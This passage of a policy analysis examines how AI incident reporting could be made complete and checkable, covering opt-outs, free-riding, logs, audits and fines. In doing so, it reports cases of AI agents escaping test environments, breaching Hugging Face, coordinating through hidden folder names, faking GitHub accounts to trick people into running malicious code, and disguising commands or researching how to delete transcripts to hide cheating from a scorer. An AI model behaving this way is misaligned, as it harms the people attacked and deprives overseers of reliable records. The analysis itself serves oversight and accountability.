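California's rules for self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare selected reports with nearly complete ones. Every company testing such cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the mandatory reports reached 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and it was still not statistically significant after allowing for late press reports. The researchers also used each source separately to assign each month a stage of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The stages matched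 in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Journalists chose which crashes to report, so the study doesn't measure what happens when developers opt out. The database also included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California, which explains some of the mismatch. Still, the press reports gave almost no indication of whether collisions were becoming more common.

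### Patterns that no single developer can see

A monitoring body can also connect reports from different companies. An attacker might ask one company's model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network and another company's model to write code that exploits them. Each request could pass for ordinary security work, and only someone with both records would see the attack.

If each developer takes part with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the body has both records needed to detect a pattern across two particular developers 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For a pattern that requires records from three particular developers, it has all three 51% of the time. At 50% participation, these figures fall to 25% and 12.5%. The body can therefore miss many connections even when most developers take part.

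Patterns are easier to find when more developers have evidence of them. If four developers hold records of the same problem and any two are enough to reveal it, the monitoring body will find it 97% of the time at 80% participation. The break-ins during Irregular's tests are an example. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape, while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed cases from Irregular's tests as well, and it was obvious that the cases had a contractor in common. Google's silence did little to hide that pattern, because three other developers had already disclosed their cases.

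A new danger probably won't have reached four developers when it first appears, so opting out is most likely to hide early patterns. The 64% figure may also be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if developers' choices were unrelated to each other and to what they have found. In the ten-developer example, if the two with the worst records both opt out, the body cannot see a problem that only those two share.

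### Cover for those with something to hide

Even a developer with a clean record makes others worse off by opting out, because its silence makes it harder to find the developers that are hiding incidents. Suppose that 100 developers could report, and that ten of them have had a serious incident and stay silent. If two others stay silent for harmless reasons, an investigator who can look into six of the 12 silent developers would expect to find five hidden incidents. If 30 others stay silent for harmless reasons, the investigator would expect to find only one or two, because only ten of the 40 silent developers are hiding something.

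The body can recover some of this by asking developers why they are not reporting and checking their answers. If 25 of the 30 developers with nothing to hide can cite a law or contract that prevents reporting, the investigator can set them aside. Ten of the remaining 15 silent developers are hiding something, so six investigations would find about four incidents. A vague reference to privacy shouldn't be enough, because a developer hiding an incident can give the same reason.

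### Who pays for a report and who gains

Suppose a report costs a developer $200,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time and helps each of ten developers, including the one that wrote it, avoid $50,000 in losses. The report is worth $500,000, but the developer that wrote it gets only $50,000 of that and is $150,000 worse off. If all ten report, each spends $200,000 and avoids $500,000 in losses, a gain of $300,000. But a developer that stops reporting while the other nine continue gains $450,000, because it still benefits from their reports and spends nothing. If they all reason this way, nobody reports and each developer loses the $300,000 gain.

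Economists studied this problem when the US government was encouraging companies to pool information about cyberattacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security more cheaply. But each firm would prefer to use the others' information and withhold its own, so sharing tends to break down unless something rewards firms for contributing. Firms that share also spend less on their own defences, so security can improve or worsen.

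*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result. In its model of firms that compete for customers, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more to larger firms and in industries whose products are close substitutes. Leading AI models are fairly close substitutes, which may help explain why the biggest developers have agreed to share some information.

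Both models concern attacks on the firms themselves, so a firm that shares information gets at least some protection in return. But many of the 2026 incidents harmed outsiders. If most of the benefit of a report goes to website owners and government agencies, the developer that files it gets a smaller share than a firm in either model and is more tempted to let others do the reporting.

A forum can reduce free-riding by sharing only with developers that contribute. In the example, a developer excluded from the pool would lose the $450,000 of free help, so it would do better to join and gain $300,000. This requires no law, but it leaves out anyone the forum doesn't admit and gives members no reason to report things that matter only to outsiders.

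Keeping customers' data for safety monitoring raises the same difficulty. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require that everything customers sent to its most capable models, and everything the models produced, be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the policy is needed because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. Catching such attacks protects their targets, who may have no dealings with Anthropic, but Anthropic could lose business if customers object to the policy. Anthropic expected objections, and Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes its warning that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

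OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers could keep using its models without OpenAI retaining their data, and noted that some other recent models had been released without that option. Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September. OpenAI's offer may not have been decisive, since Anthropic's customers had objected from the start and Anthropic was already working on an alternative in August. But a rule that applied to both companies would have removed the risk that worried Anthropic most.

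### Who is outside the present arrangements

Only the six members can share information under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers weaknesses in frontier models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model's newly discovered hacking ability is clearly covered. An internet connection that a contractor mistakenly left open in a test is less clearly covered, because the weakness was in the test and not in the model.

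In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or a few supply most of the material. It also planned to test sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this expansion as future work.

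xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the most prominent American developer outside the agreement. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also outside the agreement. SpaceX has signed the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch without signing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Since the accord doesn't cover incident reports, SpaceX's signature does little to make up for xAI's absence from the Forum.

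Developers can also decline to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in July 2025. They must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, but the code's deadlines and standard contents for those reports do not apply to them, so the AI Office may find their reports harder to compare with those from signatories.

People who run downloadable models on their own computers are the hardest group to include. The developer can't see what they do, and no log exists unless they keep one. Abraham and colleagues contrast deepfake software with self-driving cars. After one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company to contact, and Uber suspended its tests immediately. Nobody could recall the deepfake software, because users had copied it thousands of times. After adjusting for press attention and the spread of the software, the researchers estimate that deepfake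 incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. The estimate relies on press reports, so it has the same weaknesses they found in the data on cars.

A law requiring developers to report would not fix this, because they would have nothing to send. Platforms and victims could report instead. The deepfake measure fell after TikTok tightened its policy in 2020, but not after later international declarations, which suggests that companies hosting the material have more influence than governments addressing anonymous users. Hosts would still be unable to report anything that users never posted.

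The remaining gap comes from customers whose contracts bar the developer from keeping their data. By default, OpenAI may keep logs of what business customers send and receive for up to 30 days, but it can exempt approved customers. It can withdraw a customer's exemption when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. But it must first tell the customer in writing, so a customer misusing the model would know to stop or go elsewhere.

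### When opting out protects someone

Some of these customers have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes firms whose rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A bank that gives its data to another company may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. A central store of such records would also be very attractive to thieves. A law firm that had to share either everything or nothing would often be right to refuse.

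Customers who opt out for privacy may also distort the average less than those who opt out to hide misbehavior, if their reasons are unrelated to how often their agents misbehave. Nobody knows whether this is true. Banks might supervise their agents more closely than most customers do, so leaving them out would make agents look worse than they are. But banks also attract attackers, so leaving them out could instead make agents look better than they are.

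The two companies' compromises are meant to let them monitor AI activity without their staff reading customers' data. Under Anthropic's system, which opened for public testing in November, records stay in storage that the customer controls, and software scans them for signs of misuse or of agents exceeding their instructions. The case files it produces contain neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Metz reported that Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the data behind it. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

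A monitoring body could accept similarly limited reports. To calculate the average, it needs only the number of incidents and agent-hours, not any prompts, provided that every developer counts the same way. If each of the ten developers in the earlier example ran a million agent-hours, the total would be 56 incidents in ten million hours, which gives the correct average of 5.6 per million. But the body would need separate figures for each developer to discover that two of them caused 40 of the 56 incidents.

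Limited reports also make it much harder to hide among the banks that report nothing. When some banks send at least a count, the body can concentrate on those that refuse to send even that. Privacy is a much weaker excuse for withholding a count than a transcript, although a very small customer's count might still reveal something about its business.

Patterns are harder to detect. If a bank and a hospital each send an alert marked "cyberattack, high severity", the body can't tell whether the same attacker was responsible unless both records share some detail, such as the address an attack came from or the name of a contractor. In July, a table showing how many break-ins each developer had suffered during tests would have pointed to Irregular only with an extra column naming the company that ran each test. A few well-chosen fields could therefore preserve many connections with little loss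 of privacy. But somebody has to choose them in advance, and detecting an unfamiliar kind of misuse may depend on a field that nobody thought to include.

A count also includes only the incidents that someone had noticed by the time it was made. Anthropic could find its April break-in because it still had the transcripts in July. A count made in April would have left the break-in out, and if Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, a search on 23 July would have gone back only to 23 June. Customers that keep their own records could address this by storing them for longer, searching them again whenever a new kind of incident is discovered, and sending the body a corrected count.

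## How can a report be checked?

Suppose the developer in the garage example reports that its agent filed one bogus application with one county. Anyone checking the report needs to know whether the agent filed that application, whether it filed others that the developer left out, and whether this developer was running the agent. Evidence that settles one of these points may not help with the others. The county's files can prove that the application arrived, but if the agent gave a false name, they may not show whose agent it was.

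One financial auditing standard also distinguishes "occurrence", meaning that the recorded events happened, from "completeness", meaning that the records include every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to AI.

### Why omissions are the hardest to find

In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. If the list of approvals is complete, an auditor can contradict the claim by finding one external email from the agent that isn't on it, even if many other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records capture every external email and must then match each one to an approval. If the auditor can neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable.

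A single unreported incident would disprove a developer's claim that "we have reported every incident", but confirming it requires a full record of what the developer's agents did. The developer usually keeps that record, and an auditor can't find unrecorded events by reading it. The auditor therefore needs a second record from someone else. In Zhao's example, it comes from the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

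Reading a sample of the developer's own records is a poor way to check a report when incidents are rare. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. An inspector who read a random fraction f of the transcripts would have a 1 − (1 − f)^6 chance of seeing at least one of the six, so a 95% chance would require reading about 55,000 transcripts. Software can search them all, but someone has to specify what to search for.

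Outsiders' tallies are no better for checking whether a developer's reports are complete. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has only 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, but a regulator could not use either list to find out what a particular developer had left out.

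### Whose agent was it?

On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had set up fake accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent used the accounts to fake support from independent users and to message real people, trying to get them or their AI assistants to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute told GitHub before publishing anything, and that GitHub then suspended the agent's account and helped notify users.

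GitHub could see what the account did but presumably didn't know who was behind it. The institute did know, and the model's developer may have known nothing. If only developers have to report, the organisation that has the facts may therefore not have to share them, while a victim who files a report may blame the developer for a test that someone else was running.

Even published reports are often vague about which model was involved. Manifold found that only 12% of the incidents on its list included the exact model and version. Without those details, a monitoring body can't easily tell whether two companies' incidents involved the same model.

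Some incidents have no single source. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised draft EU guidance for assuming that one system causes each incident. In their example, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market pushed prices up by reacting to one another without explicit coordination. Each company could truthfully report that its own algorithm had worked as intended. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution, which identifiers attached to agents could help to provide.

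### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Means of checking | Is the report true? | Is anything missing? | Is it the right developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant logs | Show that nobody changed an entry later | Only where a separate recorder covers the activity | Yes, if entries identify the model |
| Data-preservation rules | Keep the evidence available | Make gaps easier to notice | Keep the evidence available |
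| Records of affected parties and cloud providers | Good evidence | Good evidence for whatever they could see | Often only an account or address |
| Outside investigators | Good evidence | Depends on their access | Good evidence |
| Official requests | Better if false answers carry a penalty | Only if officials ask the right question | Can compel an answer if legally binding |
| Whistleblowers | Need confirmation from records | Often the best lead | Often know |
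| Cryptographic proofs | Good for narrow facts | No | Can prove which model wrote a text |

### Logs and other people's records

Each entry in a tamper-resistant log usually includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The developer also has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider from time to time, because otherwise the developer could rewrite the whole log without being detected.

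The technique is mature. *Right to History* (2026) reports that public logs of this general kind already cover billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also cites a design that needs only three kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. But such a log protects entries only once they are made, so a developer or an agent can still leave an event out or record something false.

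*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which separate recorders, outside the agent's control, log each time the agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, stores a memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if someone removes entry 4,012, the jump from 4,011 to 4,013 reveals the deletion. This works only on channels that have a recorder. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents communicated through folder names in the cache of an internal software store. A recorder of messages between agents would probably have missed that, although one covering tool use might have caught the commands.

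Logs also have to be kept until someone needs them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so running the agent again is not a reliable way to recover lost evidence. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Such a rule could not verify a report by itself, but an inspector can notice a missing month of logs much more easily than an unreported incident. The EU will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. This requirement comes too late for the incidents of 2026 and applies to finished high-risk systems, not general-purpose models under test.

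Records kept by outside parties are the best routine check for omissions. Zhao recommends comparing them with the agent's log in both directions. An outside entry with no match in the log suggests that the log is missing something. Cloud providers are well placed to help because they may be able to see a connection leaving a test environment that is supposed to have none. In September, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from its faulty test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

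A provider's records are less useful when the provider is also the developer, as with Google, which runs its own cloud. Small organisations may keep no useful logs, and an agent that reads a file without changing anything may leave no trace that the owner would think to look for.

### Official questions and whistleblowers

Casar's correspondence with Anthropic shows that an official request without legal force can achieve little. He wrote on 10 August and received an answer two weeks later. By his account, Anthropic withheld the logs he had asked for and did not fully answer most of his questions. He had asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had disclosed those events to anyone. Casar said the response did not address this direct question about omissions. Anthropic did assure him that the safeguards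 on its public products would have prevented the three incidents, but he said nobody could evaluate that claim without the logs.

A subpoena is harder to decline than a request. ITWeb reported that California's attorney general served one on OpenAI in September. But officials with subpoena power may not know what to ask for. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes an article in which Arnold and Llerena said that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach. They want a federal investigative body that can compel documents and testimony.

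Whistleblowers can tell a monitoring body where to look. An engineer may know about an incident that was never formally logged, or that managers decided not to report. The Reuters report on DseWiki relied partly on insiders, but they disagreed with OpenAI about the company's lawyers, and outsiders could not settle the disagreement without documents. Employees also see only part of what a large company's agents do. Their accounts are most valuable when preserved records can confirm them.

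### Proofs that keep secrets

A developer may refuse to hand over records because they contain trade secrets or customers' data. Two kinds of technology can reduce this problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that uses them to prove which model wrote a reply. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. A monitoring body could use this to confirm that a transcript came from the model named in a report. The proofs would not show that the developer had submitted every transcript, and they would not keep a customer's conversation private, because the checker needs the prompt and the reply.

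Zero-knowledge checking has improved quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described it as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype needs about 72 to 94 times the normal computing time per graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for 1,024 tokens (small chunks of text) takes about 17 seconds to check.

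But 1,024 tokens is also the most text it can handle, while transcripts from the Hugging Face incident often ran to many millions. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the system works only with models that activate part of their network at a time, and that its proof may not match a reply generated with the random sampling that chatbots commonly use. The system is therefore far from able to prove what an agent did over several days.

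Confidential computing is closer to practical use. A developer and a monitoring body agree on a program, and special hardware runs it on the developer's data without showing the data to the body. The program might return only the number of times agents contacted an unauthorised website. An article in Lawfare describes a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that the approach could work at scale today. The count would still miss any contacts that were not in the records the developer loaded.

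### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside check of any 2026 incident. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about $400,000 in free computing credits but no other payment.

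OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It could redact any non-public information beyond a basic description of the terms. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't run the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

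On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a poor basis for judging completeness, because the search would miss agents that had done something else. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, from every agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

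They then made the two-way comparison that Zhao recommends. They picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, about ten of the 100 should have had no match. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that the dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

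The investigators could therefore confirm that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They attributed about 95% of the agents to the unreleased model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts also supported Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, so this agreement is stronger evidence than a second document from OpenAI would have been.

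The investigators also found that agents had researched how to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts to hide cheating from an automated scorer. When Arnold and Llerena applied the state laws' deception test in July, they left open whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators could answer that question because OpenAI had given them access. California officials nevertheless said in September that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI.

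More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had successfully disguised as other commands, which weakens the transcripts as evidence. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. Agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster running the software store by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't independently confirm OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

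The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. Wijk told The Indian Express that the model was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The investigators found no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have spotted one.

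The METR team's investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, what happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July, or whether agents had used the main board to attack anyone else. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period, and OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

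Investigators who need a developer's invitation may also hesitate to offend it. Wijk and his co-authors admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for twice extending their access, since a company determined to hide more could have ended it after two days.

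Two later arrangements between Anthropic and METR had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that a METR review in October relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic that month gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

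Deeper access can expose a misleading report. For one review, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the company's public risk report had understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. A closer reading of the public report would not have revealed this. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions made METR's own work harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could at least disclose that there were redactions.

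### When does it pay to report?

Whether a developer obeys a reporting duty depends partly on how likely it is that someone will discover an omission. Suppose an event will cost the developer c in liability and reputation once people know about it. If the developer conceals the event, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and the developer then pays a fine F as well. Reporting costs c for certain, while concealment costs p(c + F) on average. A developer that cares only about money will report if:

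c ≤ p(c + F), or p ≥ c/(c + F).

If c is $5 million, a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is at least 83%. A $15 million fine lowers that minimum to 25%.

The table compares the maximum fines in the states ($1 million and $3 million) with the maximum in the EU (€15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover). The $3 million fine, for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, is not yet in force. The last column assumes a company with $20 billion in turnover, and the table counts one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

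| Cost once the event is known | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $15 million fine | $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 83% | 63% | 25% | 0.8% |
| $100 million | 99% | 97% | 87% | 14% |

The second row is more worrying for the states because their laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and enormous damage, and such an event could easily cost a developer $100 million. A fixed fine of $1 million then adds almost no incentive to report. The EU's turnover-based fine is a far stronger incentive, provided that officials would impose something close to the maximum.

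These percentages apply only when the law covers the event. When it doesn't, F is zero and the required chance of discovery is 100%. For most of the 2026 incidents, broadening the law's definition would therefore have mattered more than raising the fine.

Nobody knows p, the chance of discovery, and it must differ greatly between incidents. It was high for the Hugging Face breach and probably low for the false police tip. If p is 10%, the fine would have to be nine times c, or $45 million when c is $5 million.

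The formula leaves out several things that favour reporting. Customers may lose more trust in a company caught concealing an incident than in one that admits it. If that extra loss of trust adds $4 million to the cost of discovery, the 83% in the first example falls to 50%. Confidentiality has an even larger effect. Suppose a private report to a state office costs the developer only $1 million, because the public never learns the details. Then reporting pays once p reaches one in six, even with a $1 million fine.

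One discovery can also lead to others. If a developer hides ten similar events, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, there is a 65% chance that at least one is discovered. If investigators then search the logs and find the other nine, reporting all ten would be slightly cheaper on average than hiding them, assuming $5 million at stake and a $3 million fine for each event. This requires that the logs are preserved and that someone has the power to search them.

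Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It omits the possibility that the developer doesn't know about the event, and the effect a duty to report might have on the developer's willingness to look. A fine years later may not deter a start-up that needs to raise money this month, and the manager who decides to stay silent may have left by then. But many employees won't break the law just because the expected fine is low.

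### Can a duty work where checking is weak?

A reporting mandate might be unnecessary for facts that outsiders can easily verify. Developers may disclose these without being forced, because customers will treat silence as bad news. If outsiders can't verify a fact, the mandate might be useless, because a dishonest developer can ignore it.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks because its two halves require different evidence. Suspicion of silent developers can force disclosure only if a developer with a clean record can show that it has left nothing out, which is very difficult. Punishing concealment requires a prosecutor to prove only one omission. Many AI incidents allow the second kind of proof but not the first. A single visit to a county's website is easy to prove once somebody knows where to look, but a developer can hardly prove that its agents never visited any others. The market can't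 do much with the developer's assurance, but the developer could still be fined if the county found a second application.

This reply doesn't cover events that leave traces only inside the developer, such as a model's private notes about concealing mistakes. Outsiders would probably never discover such events on their own, so p would be close to zero without inspectors or insiders.

Even then, a duty to report can have some effect, because it makes somebody at the company write down what it knows by a certain date, and later evidence may contradict that account. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* makes a similar point about disclosures in general, which give outsiders a record to compare with the company's later claims and conduct. A list of affected systems and dates would be much more useful for this than a vague form with a one-sentence summary.

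A legal duty to report can also protect whistleblowers, because an employee who reveals that a company withheld information is then reporting an offence, where otherwise they might only be breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain safety staff who tell the authorities that their employer has broken the Act. Once concealment is an offence, a company's lawyers can also no longer treat it as an option, which probably matters more at a large firm than the size of the fine.

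The main danger of a weakly checked reporting duty is that only honest developers will obey it. They would then bear the burden of reporting, while the monitoring body would get the same misleading average as it would from volunteers. It may trust that average more because the law requires everyone to report. A legislature that can't yet check for omissions could reduce this risk by requiring developers to preserve their logs and by funding random comparisons with cloud providers' records. Until those comparisons exist, the body should describe its published totals as the number of incidents developers chose to report.

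## Does a duty to report discourage looking and candour?

Fines and inspections discourage a developer from hiding what it knows, but they can also discourage it from investigating. A developer that never searches its logs has nothing to conceal, and one that does search may write its report with a future lawsuit in mind. Critics of reporting duties also worry that reports expose secrets and that trivial reports make serious ones harder to notice.

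### Paying for bad news

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. As in Dye's model, buyers can't tell a company that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or risky, and its developer doesn't know which. The developer earns $9 million if buyers know the agent is safe, $1 million if they know it is risky, and $4 million if they think the chances are even. Developers can find out with a test, which costs $2 million for half of them and $4 million for the other half.

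| Developer's profit before paying for the test | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Test shows the agent is safe | $9 million | $9 million |
| Test shows the agent is risky | $2.8 million (stays silent) | $1 million |
| Average if it tests | $5.9 million | $5 million |
| If it doesn't test | $2.8 million | $4 million |
| Most it would pay for the test | $3.1 million | $1 million |

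If developers must disclose, knowing the risk still helps them set a better price, but this makes the test worth only $1 million, so nobody buys it. If disclosure is voluntary, the developers with the cheaper test buy it and hide bad results. Two-thirds of silent developers then have risky agents, so buyers pay less for any silent developer's agent, and each of these developers earns about $2.8 million. The test is worth more when disclosure is voluntary, partly because a developer can hide a bad result and partly because buyers are as suspicious of a developer that skips the test as of one that hides a bad result.

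Buyers therefore hear some good news that nobody would have discovered under a duty. Whether this makes society better off depends on the cost of the tests. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the combined gain to the developer and its buyers averages $6 million under the duty and $5.5 million without it, because the extra tests cost more than the information is worth. If every developer could test for $1.2 million, the voluntary rule would produce the larger gain, at $6.3 million. Polinsky and Shavell also found that either rule can be better, and could not describe in simple terms when each one is.

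Their model assumes that companies can learn about a risk but can't fix it, which makes the objection look stronger than it often is for AI. Suppose a $3 million repair would make a risky agent safe, and buyers could confirm the repair. A developer with a bad result would then fix the agent and advertise it as safe, leaving $6 million after the repair. The test would be worth $3.5 million under either rule, so the duty would not discourage testing. The duty would reduce the test's value if the repair cost $7 million, or if the test uncovered harm that had already happened.

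If companies had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful they had been, that liability would work like the full warranty Grossman suggested, and Polinsky and Shavell's two rules would have the same effect as each other. Strangers who can't trace the agent that harmed them would gain less from this liability.

Shavell, one of the two economists, had earlier concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. Only buyers, such as an oil company surveying land before it makes an offer, may need the freedom to keep quiet. AI developers are sellers, so this result supports a duty to report. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that the case for a duty is weaker when sellers know more than buyers even before investigating, and that a voluntary rule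 can then be better. AI developers are often in that position, since an engineer who has watched an agent behave oddly already has some idea what a full investigation would find.

There is little evidence from AI itself. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI reviewed many more, when they had little legal obligation to report what they found. This is consistent with the objection, but both companies also had good reasons to search after the Hugging Face breach, and nobody can say whether a broader duty would have stopped them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* acknowledges that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. But it also suggests that developers may be less inclined to rush ahead at the expense of safety if they must publish their results.

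### Requiring the test as well

The obvious remedy is to require developers to test and monitor their agents as well as report the results, so that they cannot avoid reporting by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should make them disclose everything they find.

Arnold and Llerena apply this to AI. If a law requires a report only when a developer conducts a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the developer gains by doing a poor one or none. They recommend setting minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company does not suffer for having looked harder than its rivals. The summaries of internal risk assessments under the state laws have some of the same weakness, since a developer that looks less thoroughly has less to summarise.

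Mandatory testing depends on officials knowing which tests to require. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that makers need not test with a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. An AI rule written in early 2026 might have required developers to test whether agents could escape a closed environment, but it is unlikely to have required them to check whether agents were sharing tips on a German wiki. A developer might do only the required tests, because any further test could produce something it had to report.

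Monitoring is easier to specify in law than testing. A law could require a developer to search its logs every month for contact with unapproved outside systems, without anyone having to guess what the agents did there. Outside testers also help, because the developer can't avoid their findings by declining to look.

The objection that a duty to report discourages looking has some force against any mandate, because no legislature can list every useful test. It is strongest for faults that would come to light only if the developer chose to look for them, and much weaker for incidents that a victim or contractor is likely to notice anyway. It applies most to a duty that starts only when the developer "discovers" an incident and does not require the developer to search.

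### What happened to the companies that disclosed

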